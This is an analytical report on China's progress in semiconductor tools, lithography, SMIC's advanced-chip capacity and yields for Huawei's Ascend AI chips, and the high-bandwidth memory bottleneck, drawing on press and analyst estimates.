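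Cleaning tools used to come mainly from Japan, but Naura now leads the Chinese market. The cleaning specialist ACM Research expects sales of up to $1.18 billion in 2026, compared with $901 million in 2025. In dry stripping, which removes leftover photoresist, China and Japan tie for first place with 35% of world sales each. Much of China's share comes from the top supplier, Mattson Technology, an American company that a Beijing investment firm bought in 2016. Dry stripping is also a small market, worth about $300 million a year, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching.

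Hwatsing Technology is a newcomer that has grown quickly by making one of the simpler kinds of chipmaking tool, machines that polish wafers flat. China's share of the world market for these machines rose from 1.5% in 2022 to nearly 11% in 2023, almost entirely because of Hwatsing. SMIC, CXMT and YMTC all use its machines. But China has lost share in tools for bonding and packaging chips since 2019.

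### Half of a new factory's tools must be Chinese

Until recently Chinese chipmakers had little reason to try domestic tools. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until US restrictions in 2023 left it no choice. Beijing has since made chipmakers buy Chinese tools even where foreign ones are still available.

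A chipmaker needs state approval to build or expand a factory in China. In 2025, officials began telling applicants to show, through their procurement tenders, that at least half of the new equipment would be Chinese. They usually reject applications that fall short. The government has never published the rule, which Reuters learned of from three people familiar with the matter. One of them said officials would prefer a share well above half and eventually want factories with only Chinese tools.

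Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* describes the requirement that half of equipment spending go to Chinese tools, which is applied most strictly to factories making older kinds of chip. Officials relax it for advanced production lines, because Chinese firms do not yet make everything those lines need. The requirement can be demanding even for factories making older chips. Suppose one spends 10 billion yuan on tools, including 2.5 billion on foreign lithography machines. To reach 50%, it has to spend 5 billion of the remaining 7.5 billion, or two-thirds, on Chinese tools, which is well above the current Chinese share in etching or deposition.

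The rule assures toolmakers of orders. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese factories will spend $53 billion on wafer-processing tools in 2027. If domestic toolmakers' share of that spending rose from 35% to 50%, their sales would grow by about $8 billion a year. They would also see how their machines perform on real wafers, which may be worth more to them than the extra sales. One of Reuters's sources said the rule had sped up Naura's work on etching by forcing the company to improve quickly.

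Switching to Chinese machines may lower the factories' yields, at least at first. Suppose a new machine performs 20 of the hundreds of steps on each wafer, and at each step it spoils 0.5% more dies than the foreign machine it replaced. The factory then loses almost 10% of its good dies (0.995^20 ≈ 0.905). Nobody outside the factories knows how large the real loss is. The leeway for advanced lines probably protects AI chip output from most of the loss, but it also gives Chinese toolmakers less practice at the nodes where they most need it.

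### Why lithography and inspection lag

Before the American controls of 2022, CSET judged that Chinese toolmakers were weak in almost every area, especially lithography, measurement and inspection. It argued that catching up would depend on access to specialised components, subsidies, technical knowledge that can be copied or stolen, the know-how of experienced engineers, and chip factories willing to test unfinished machines.

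Toolmakers mostly assemble parts that other firms make, so components come first. ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, and each of its EUV machines has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The hardest parts to replace come from firms that ASML partly or wholly controls. Its optics come from a subsidiary of Germany's Carl Zeiss that works only for ASML and is 24.9% owned by it. ASML bought Cymer, its supplier of light sources, in 2013. A Chinese rival can't order the same lenses or lasers, so someone in China has to learn to make them. Inspection machines have a similar problem, since they need precise optics and light sources to find flaws smaller than the circuits. SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, showed around 30 tools at a trade fair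 in March 2025, including some for measurement, but this is weak evidence of what they can do in a factory.

Money is less of an obstacle. CSET thought the available subsidies probably exceeded what such a young industry could spend efficiently. China has also recruited engineers from ASML. Chinese toolmakers have had more trouble finding customers, especially for lithography machines. AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese semiconductor executive who told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics had verified the country's homegrown machines but that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its factory.

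Order records also suggest that the Chinese share in lithography is much smaller than 18% by value. Reuters found that state-affiliated organisations placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan. The average order was about 2 million yuan, while a single ASML machine of an older DUV type, known as KrF, costs about 100 million, so most of the orders must have been for parts or very simple machines. ASML sells several times 850 million yuan's worth of machines to China in an average month, and the 421 orders come to a percent or two of Chinese spending on lithography. The 18% is probably a share of machines rather than spending, or includes purchases that public tenders miss. Tom's Hardware notes that most of it is in packaging and older kinds of chip.

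### The first Chinese immersion machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002 to build DUV machines and was China's main hope in lithography for two decades. According to AI Futures Project, only its simplest machines have sold steadily, mostly for packaging. Tom's Hardware reports that SMEE's 90-nanometre model was in mass production by May 2025, but AI Futures Project describes sales of that model as negligible. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract, worth about 110 million yuan, for a KrF machine that prints 110-nanometre features. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company showed a new generation of machines that were moving into volume production. SMEE says that more than 90% of their key components are Chinese, but that figure is not very informative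 if the rest includes the lens or the laser.

A factory without EUV needs immersion DUV machines to make 7-nanometre chips. These machines hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns, and ASML has about 99% of the world market for them. Reuters reported in July 2026 that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, had started to produce a Chinese version (Potkin, 2026). Aishengna has absorbed engineering teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier affiliate. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's prototype in 2025. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers.

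Potkin's source called this mass production, but it amounts to only five machines a year, while ASML delivers about 130. The source also said that the Chinese machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. It reportedly prints 28-nanometre chips in a single exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with multipatterning. But Aishengna has not published the machine's speed or its overlay, the alignment accuracy that multipatterning depends on. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres. The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng prototype with ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008 or 2009.

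Many critical components still come from Japan, and supplier delays have limited output in 2026 to about five machines. A domestic machine with Japanese parts protects China against a Dutch ban only if Japan doesn't join it.

Forecasts of what comes next differ by about a decade, mainly because they are about different things. The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce. AI Futures Project asked when Chinese machines will make 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale, which is the date that matters for AI chips, and arrived at the mid-2030s. One of its two methods matches the Yuliangsheng prototype of 2025 to ASML's machines of 2007. From there, ASML took 8 years to ship a model capable of 7 nanometres, and it was 11 years before TSMC used such machines for commercial 7-nanometre production:

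*2025 + 8 = 2033*

*2025 + 11 = 2036*

Each year of error in matching Chinese machines to ASML's moves the result by one year. If Aishengna's 2026 machines really equal the NXT:1950i, which AI Futures Project dates to 2009, the same calculation gives 2032 to 2035. UBS's analysts think China is about where ASML was in 2004, which would give 2037 to 2040.

The method is biased towards a late date, because part of ASML's 11 years passed while no chipmaker was ready to make 7-nanometre chips. SMIC already makes them on ASML's machines and knows what it needs. On the other hand, ASML worked with the world's best chipmakers and with suppliers that had decades of experience. The early 2030s look more likely than 2040, but it would be surprising if Chinese lithography machines added much to the supply of AI chips before 2030.

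ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, is more dismissive. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) quotes him as saying in October that Chinese lithography makers had not made significant progress and were no competitive threat. He has good reason to reassure investors, since ASML's shares fell more than 8% the day The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported the Chinese machines.

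### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

China has a second, more secret lithography project. *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* (Potkin, December 2025) describes a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project said a team that included former ASML engineers finished the prototype in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's technology. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the thousands of engineers involved across the country.

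The machine generates EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. It fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's most advanced EUV machines are about the size of a school bus. The team failed to match ASML's dimensions and built the prototype larger to get more power. The machine also still relies on foreign parts. The team salvaged some from older ASML equipment, bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer, and used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon of Japan. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts, with a camera over each desk and a bonus for success.

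The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project told Potkin that 2030 was more realistic. Some later accounts, including The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade*, give 2028 as a target for mass production, a much larger step than Potkin's sources described.

The mirrors are the main problem. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, if such a mirror were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be the size of a toy car. Zeiss is the only company that makes some of these mirrors for ASML, and each takes months to make. Even the best mirrors absorb around 30% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028). An institute in Changchun supplied optics good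 enough to get the prototype running in early 2025, but they still needed a lot of refinement.

Because of these losses, the machine needs a very powerful light source, and most of the news since has been about light sources. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main difficulties. The prototype produces 15 watts, compared with about 600 for ASML's production sources, so with the same mirrors and photoresist it would take about 40 times as long to expose each wafer. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method. A third team, led by ASML's former head of light source technology, Lin Nan,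 converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into usable light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%.

There is no public sign that the Shenzhen machine itself has got much further. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that it had not yet exposed a wafer. South Korean specialists quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspect that such announcements of progress are meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said that a Chinese DUV machine had attracted attention a few years earlier, but that he had never heard of anyone using it in mass production.

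### From light to volume production

Besides generating EUV light, a lithography machine needs mirrors that carry the pattern from the mask to the wafer without blurring it. It must also place each layer within a few nanometres of the one below, and control stray particles and the hydrogen around its optics. The factory needs masks, thin films called pellicles that keep dust off them, and photoresists that respond to EUV light. Chinese firms have barely begun work on EUV photoresists, and AI Futures Project puts their share of even DUV photoresists below 1%.

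With all of that in place, the team can make a working chip. To make chips at a reasonable cost, the machine has to run quickly, day after day, with a good yield. Engineers can only achieve this by installing it in a chip factory, running many wafers and tracing each fault to the machine or another step in the process. Suppliers then have to produce every component in quantity.

ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and sent machines to research partners in 2006. TSMC and Samsung first made commercial chips with EUV in 2018 and 2019. ASML almost ran out of money during development, and its largest customers invested in the company to keep the work going.

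AI Futures Project compares the Shenzhen prototype with ASML's research machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's first 5-nanometre chips. The same gap would put large-scale production in China between 2037 and 2039. A second method, which counts from the start of serious EUV work in each country, gives 2038 to 2044. UBS thinks a Chinese EUV tool is unlikely within a decade.

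China has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows that the approach works, and it can skip dead ends such as xenon, which ASML tried in its light source before settling on tin. It can hire people who have solved these problems before, and it has much better AI to help with software and simulation. Working chips made with EUV by about 2030 therefore seem possible. But ASML took more than a decade to go from research machines to volume production, and even if China halved that time, EUV would not affect its supply of AI chips until the 2030s.

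### Production still runs on ASML's machines

Until then, every advanced chip made in China depends on DUV machines from ASML. AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Dutch and American rules now block many advanced models and limit which factories may buy them. SMIC's advanced factories cannot get new immersion machines. But ASML may still sell one immersion model in China, the NXT:1980Di, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. This model can make 7-nanometre chips with multipatterning.

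China's share of ASML's sales has fallen a long way:

| Period | China's share of ASML's machine sales |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 41% |
| 2025 | 33% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 23% |

ASML's sales to the rest of the world have boomed, so China's share of its machine sales fell by almost half in the year to the third quarter of 2026, even though China's purchases probably fell by less than a fifth. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) puts sales to mainland China that quarter at about €2.7 billion, which is 23% of ASML's total sales of €11.7 billion. But ASML normally reports country shares of machine sales alone, without servicing and upgrades. Machine sales were about €8.4 billion, so China's purchases were probably closer to €1.9 billion. A year earlier, China accounted for 42% of machine sales of about €5.5 billion, or about €2.3 billion,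 according to Taipei Times (2025).

Sales to China also recovered quickly within 2026. China's 14% share in the second quarter would amount to at most €1.3 billion, even if it applied to all of the €9.3 billion in sales that ASML (2026) reported. Chinese factories are still buying what they can get, despite Beijing's plans for self-sufficiency. Sales figures do not show how many of these machines go to advanced production lines, and many will make older kinds of chip.

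The machines already in China also need spare parts and regular maintenance, and ASML's own engineers do much of this work. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would ban this servicing. That could reduce output from existing factories, whereas a ban on new sales only slows their growth. Chinese factories have been preparing for a servicing ban by using independent engineers and grey-market parts for their older ASML machines. After the 2023 restrictions stopped Lam Research from servicing some of its etching equipment in China, Naura developed replacements for the worn parts that hold wafers in place. The lenses and lasers in immersion machines would be much harder to copy.

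## How many AI processor dies can Chinese factories make?

A factory's yearly output of working dies is the number of wafers it processes, times the number of dies that fit on a wafer, times the yield. SMIC, which runs nearly all of China's 7-nanometre production, publishes none of these figures for those lines. Analysts estimate them from tool purchases, dismantled chips and industry contacts, and their wafer counts alone differ by more than a factor of two.

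### Capacity on paper and wafers in production

SemiAnalysis is the most optimistic about SMIC. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2025, and called that estimate conservative. In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that the whole country was producing far fewer such wafers, under 20,000 a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* adds estimates from the bank UBS, which seem to cover a wider range of factories.

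| Estimate | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei | All of China, 7 nm and 5 nm class | Under 20,000 in early 2026; target of 100,000 within one to two years |
| UBS | "Advanced" factories, apparently 28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026; target of 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 |

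UBS's figures for "capacity expansion" could mean either total capacity or the amount added each year. If they are annual additions, 2025 and 2026 together bring 80,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, and another year at the same pace would reach the 2027 target. If they are totals, China would have to almost triple its capacity in a single year to reach that target. The figures are only a loose upper limit on capacity for AI processors, because they include lines at 22 or 28 nanometres, which are too old to make chips like Huawei's Ascend.

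Nikkei's and SemiAnalysis's figures may differ partly because one counts wafers processed and the other counts capacity installed. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key machines early but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so some of the machines might not be part of working production lines in 2026. He expected SMIC to add about 40,000 wafers a month that year across all its processes. SemiAnalysis's forecast rise from 45,000 to 60,000 would take up more than a third of this, and Tom's Hardware expects much of the new capacity to go to older kinds of chip.

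Some of Nikkei's sources also mentioned a target of another 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030. SMIC's total capacity in mid-2026 was about 1.1 million wafers a month in 8-inch equivalents, according to AnySilicon, or roughly 490,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips. To meet the target, China would have to add about as much capacity as SMIC has in total, all of it for advanced chips. Lithography machines are too scarce for that to be a realistic forecast.

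### N+2, N+3 and N+4

SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre chips by 2022, on a process called N+1. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) give the dimensions of two later versions, N+2 and N+3, and estimate what could come next.

| Process | Millions of transistors per mm² | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| N+2 | About 93 (inferred) | SMIC-made Ascend 910 dies, Cambricon's Siyuan 590 |
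| N+3 | 113 (measured) | Ascend 950, and the 960 planned for 2027 |
| N+4 | About 138 (projected) | Probably the Ascend 970, planned for late 2028 |

The density figure for N+2 comes from comparing the sizes of standard cells, the small blocks of transistors that designers repeat across a chip. On N+3 the cell is 228 nanometres tall and the transistor gates are 57 nanometres apart, compared with 252 and 63 on N+2. The N+3 cell therefore covers about 82% of the area of the N+2 cell, so N+2 has about 82% of N+3's density, or about 93 million transistors per square millimetre.

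For N+4, Ahmad and Wagner assume a cell height of 198 nanometres and a gate spacing of 54 nanometres. Connecting cells this small would probably require SMIC to use quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer. They think each change is plausible on its own, but that combining them would be harder than moving from N+2 to N+3 and would leave less room for error. The extra patterning steps could also reduce the number of wafers SMIC can make.

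### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Dust and small processing errors leave defects scattered across each wafer. If the defects fall at random, and any one of them ruins the die it lands on, then

*yield ≈ e^(−D × A)*

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an example based on Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which has an area of 137 square millimetres, and assumes that 70% of the dies work. In that case:

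*D = −ln(0.70) / 137 ≈ 0.0026 defects per mm²*

SMIC has not disclosed its defect density, so 0.0026 defects per mm² is only an illustration. At that density, a 400 mm² die, the size in the Ascend 950, would yield about 35% (e^−1.04), and a 665 mm² die, the size in the older Ascend 910C, about 18% (e^−1.73).

A wafer has room for about 143 complete dies of the smaller type or 80 of the larger. About 50 of the small dies or 14 of the large ones work. Each chip uses two logic dies, so one wafer supplies enough for about 25 Ascend 950s or 7 Ascend 910Cs. At 5,000 wafers a month, or 60,000 a year, SMIC could make the dies for about 1.5 million Ascend 950s or 430,000 910Cs a year.

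The next table repeats the calculation with a better and a worse defect density, again for 5,000 wafers a month.

| Defects per mm² | Yield, 400 mm² die | Ascend 950s a year | Yield, 665 mm² die | Ascend 910Cs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0018 | 49% | 2.1 million | 30% | 730,000 |
| 0.0026 | 35% | 1.5 million | 18% | 430,000 |
| 0.0040 | 20% | 870,000 | 7% | 170,000 |

The better and worse defect densities match yields analysts have reported. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's yield on AI chips to be 30% by the end of 2025. If that refers to a 665 mm² die, the defect density is 0.0018 per mm². TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) estimates yields of around 20% for N+3 and N+4, which implies a defect density of 0.0040 per mm² for a 400 mm² die.

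These totals don't account for chips that fail during packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages worked for earlier Ascend chips. At that rate, the 1.5 million in the middle row would fall to 1.2 million.

Smaller dies give Huawei 3.6 times as many chips per wafer in the middle case. Each Ascend 950 has 60% as much logic silicon as a 910C, so this change alone raises computing power by less, but the area of working silicon per wafer still more than doubles. The advantage grows with defect density, from 2.9 times as many chips at the lowest density to 5.2 times at the highest. A company with TSMC's yields can use dies close to the maximum size, but at SMIC only about 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the illustrative defect density. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also discusses joining smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for China to make up for its older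 processes.

The formula probably underestimates how many AI chips are usable, because these chips contain many identical processing cores. A designer can include a few spares, or switch off a faulty core and sell the chip as a slower model. But the 70% assumption is for a phone chip made on N+2, while the Ascend 950 uses N+3, a newer process that needs more patterning steps.

Huawei may not get more working dies by choosing N+3 over N+2. A design that takes up 400 mm² on N+3 would need about 490 mm² on N+2. At 0.0026 defects per square millimetre, an N+2 wafer would hold about 32 working copies, compared with 29 on an N+3 wafer with a 20% yield. N+3 produces more working dies only if its defect density is less than about 40% higher than N+2's. TrendForce regards N+2 as the cheapest way for Chinese designers to make chips in volume, which is consistent with this arithmetic. Huawei either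 gets yields above 20% on N+3 or accepts fewer dies in return for other benefits, such as lower power use.

### Eight months from wafer to product

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about six months to process a wafer of Ascend dies, and that packaging and module assembly take another two. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* compares this with 90 to 100 days for a wafer at TSMC on similar processes, plus one to two months for packaging. SMIC therefore takes a little under twice as long in total. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives a wider gap, eight months against about three, but its TSMC figure seems to leave out packaging.

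Multipatterning explains only part of the delay, since TSMC's original 7-nanometre process also used DUV alone and was much faster. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better lithography machines, or slower tools and less automation.

A long production cycle delays the output from new capacity, though it does not by itself reduce the number of wafers that leave the factory each month. Chips finished in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026. The capacity SMIC has at the end of 2026 will determine output from about September 2027. Slow processing also delays learning, because an engineer who changes an early step waits up to six months to see the effect on finished dies. SMIC can therefore test such a change through to finished dies only about twice a year, compared with nearly four times at TSMC.

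### Factories built for Huawei, and Hua Hong

Huawei appears to be building a second source of supply. Patel and colleagues say it spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer that year. They believe Huawei owns and runs several factories registered under other companies' names. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) describes an alleged network of at least 11 factories, some of them for memory chips. Huawei denies that the network exists.

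Two of the companies linked to Huawei are working on advanced logic chips. According to TrendForce's account of the Nikkei report, PengXinWei is a research base with pilot production lines, and Dongguan Guangmao Technologies is aiming for chips more advanced than 10 nanometres. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated plants that could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines.

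Patel and colleagues note that export controls do not cover all of Huawei's factories. For example, a new company with no record of advanced production may still be able to buy ASML's NXT:1980Di lithography machine, which SMIC cannot buy for its advanced lines. But a pilot line makes few wafers, and a new factory usually starts with poor yields. 3DTested doubted in 2025 that Huawei's own factory was good enough for data-centre chips. Given these limits and the eight-month cycle, these plants probably add very little to the supply of AI chips in 2026, though they could matter a good deal by 2028.

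Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has a shorter path because it can copy SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on government orders. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. At the illustrative defect density, 3,000 wafers a month would provide enough dies for about 900,000 Ascend 950s a year. However, Hua Hong is unlikely to match SMIC's yields at first, and few of those chips would be ready before the second half of 2027.

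### Fifteen designers and one foundry

Until those factories are ready, nearly all Chinese AI chip designers depend on SMIC. TrendForce lists seven that use SMIC's N+2 process for their best products: Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, and the chip divisions of Alibaba and Baidu. By July 2026, 15 companies were seeking SMIC's capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026), a DIGITIMES commentary. The commentary describes the shortage of SMIC capacity as a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips.

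Cambricon has the most ambitious plans after Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that the company wants to deliver half a million AI chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output. Up to 300,000 would be its top models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. Bloomberg put the yield on Cambricon's largest dies at about 20%. TrendForce doubted that SMIC could supply enough wafers, partly because restrictions on equipment and spare parts limit SMIC's growth and switching to Chinese tools has made its production lines less stable. TrendForce also thought mass production of the 690 might slip to the second half of 2026. JP Morgan was more hopeful, forecasting 300,000 to 350,000 large Cambricon dies in 2026, up from 25,000 to 30,000 in 2025.

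Phones use the same lines. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* reports that the company passed this milestone in October 2026, counting from 2023. Huawei returned to making its own phone processors late that year, so this works out at about 2.7 million chips a month. Combined with the yields above, these figures give a rough idea of how many wafers the main products need:

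| Product | Assumptions | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin chips | 2.7 million a month, dies of 107 to 137 mm², 0.0026 defects per mm² | 6,000–8,400 |
| Ascend 950 | 1.07 million finished in 2026 (Epoch AI's estimate), 20 to 35% of dies and 80% of packages work | 4,400–7,700 |
| Cambricon | 325,000 dies of about 700 mm², 20% yield | 1,800 |
| Total | | 12,200–17,900 |

The total leaves out the smaller designers and assumes that SMIC made every Kirin chip on a 7-nanometre process, but it is close to Nikkei's figure of just under 20,000. If SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month, more than half of that capacity would have been idle, and 15 companies would have had little reason to compete for it. Much worse yields than anyone has reported could also explain the shortage, but it seems more likely that SMIC's usable capacity in early 2026 was nearer to 20,000 wafers a month than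 to 45,000.

SMIC's published results don't show how many AI processor dies it can make, because they cover the whole company. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. Hua Hong ran at 102.8%, according to *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (TrendForce, 2026). Both companies mostly make older types of chips, many of which AI data centres also need for jobs such as managing power.

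### Do logic dies limit China's output?

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production by the end of that year. Ten months later, Liang and Li described a severe shortage of SMIC's wafers. Much of the disagreement is about timing, yield, and the share of wafers that go to phones.

Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. Even if they meant a million a year, at least a quarter of the 665 mm² dies would have to work, compared with 18% in the example above. According to 3DTested, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make over 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026, using half its capacity and with a yield below 50%. Half of SemiAnalysis's own capacity estimate of 60,000 wafers a month comes to 90,000 wafers over three months, which have room for 7.2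 million 665 mm² dies. Making 5 million working dies from those wafers would require a yield of almost 70%, so the forecast does not fit the capacity estimate.

The banks' forecasts are far lower. JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 600,000 to 650,000 Ascend dies of 700 mm² in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025 alone, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million single-die 910Bs. That is also more than the 1.5 million in the SemiAnalysis estimate that McGuire cites, which may count chips instead of dies. At the illustrative defect density, JP Morgan's 2026 forecast would take only about 5,600 wafers a month, an eighth of the capacity SemiAnalysis estimates, so the bank must expect either much less capacity or Huawei to get only a small share of it.

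The number of AI dies Huawei gets depends partly on how much of SMIC's capacity goes to phone processors. Patel and colleagues argue that China has no strategic reason to make phone processors at SMIC, because Xiaomi and Oppo can still order theirs from TSMC and Huawei could make fewer. If SMIC switched 8,400 wafers a month from Kirin chips to the Ascend 950, it could make the dies for another 2.5 million AI chips a year. Huawei has shown no sign of giving up its phones and is already testing the Kirin chip for 2027. Phone processors also make better business sense on a process with many defects, because their dies are small. But Huawei or the government could reverse this choice within months, whereas adding lithography capacity takes years.

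Timing makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. Patel and colleagues described the capacity that SMIC was expected to have by the end of 2025, but chips started on new lines at that date would not be finished until about August 2026. In July, Chinese designers were still relying on wafers started in 2025.

The claim that logic no longer limits production was also relative to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which was even scarcer for Huawei. The claim can be true even while Cambricon or Biren struggles to get enough wafers, because wafers that go to Huawei are unavailable to them.

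HBM may not be the tighter limit for all of Huawei's chips either. The Ascend 950PR uses slower memory instead. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of them in 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that this will not meet demand. For this chip, SMIC's wafers may well be the tighter limit. Epoch AI argues that Huawei could stretch its scarce HBM in later designs by pairing each gigabyte with more computing power, but each chip would then need more logic silicon, and SMIC's output could become the bottleneck again.

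## Why is memory the tighter limit?

An Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's newest chip that uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), contains two logic dies and at least 32 memory dies. Only one Chinese company, CXMT, makes DRAM on a large scale, and it had barely started on HBM in 2026. Chinese officials also seem to regard memory as the main problem. In trade talks in 2025 they asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, and Patel and colleagues point out that the officials did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

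### Why ordinary memory is too slow

For every token it writes, a chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory, along with a cache of earlier calculations about the conversation. If that comes to 80 gigabytes, the 950DT, whose memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, can write at most 50 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is. With memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, the limit would be 20 tokens a second.

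A server can answer many users at once and share each reading of the weights among them. But each user has a separate cache that grows with the conversation, so memory becomes the limit again. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* calls the result a "memory wall", where arithmetic has improved faster than memory and processors sit idle waiting for data.

Processing a prompt requires far fewer memory reads per token than generating a response. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process many of them each time it reads the weights, and its arithmetic speed is usually what limits the speed of this step.

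HBM is fast mainly because it has so many wires. In HBM3E, the fifth of six generations so far, a stack has 1,024 data connections that each carry up to 9.6 gigabits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes:

*1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,229 gigabytes a second*

A circuit board has no room for that many wires, so HBM has to sit right beside the logic die on the interposer. Space along that die's edge is scarce, so memory makers stack memory chips to fit more in.

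### How a stack is made

*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes the process. The memory maker starts with a wafer of DRAM dies designed with room for vertical connections. Etching machines cut deep holes into the dies, and other tools fill them with copper. The factory then attaches the wafer to a carrier, grinds down the back until the copper shows, and puts tiny solder bumps on both sides. The wafer may then be only about 50 micrometres thick, so it warps and cracks easily.

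Machines cut out the dies and stack 8 or 12 of them on a base die, which handles communication with the processor. They can press each die into place with heat, or melt all the joints at once and fill the gaps with resin. The factory tests the dies before stacking and the finished stack afterward.

The vertical connections take up space that could have stored data. SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, while one of its ordinary DRAM chips stores 0.296.

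Stacking also multiplies losses, because one bad joint can ruin a stack of otherwise good dies. If each joint has the same chance of working, the share of good stacks is that chance multiplied by itself once for every die:

| Chance that each joint works | Good stacks, 8 dies | Good stacks, 12 dies |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |

This simple rule is too optimistic for tall stacks, because a slight tilt that is harmless after a few layers can become unacceptable higher up.

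Testing the dies before stacking them prevents an even worse loss. If only 35% of dies worked and a factory stacked them untested, about one eight-die stack in 4,400 would contain only good dies. With testing, the factory discards the bad 65% before stacking, so the loss doesn't compound with each layer.

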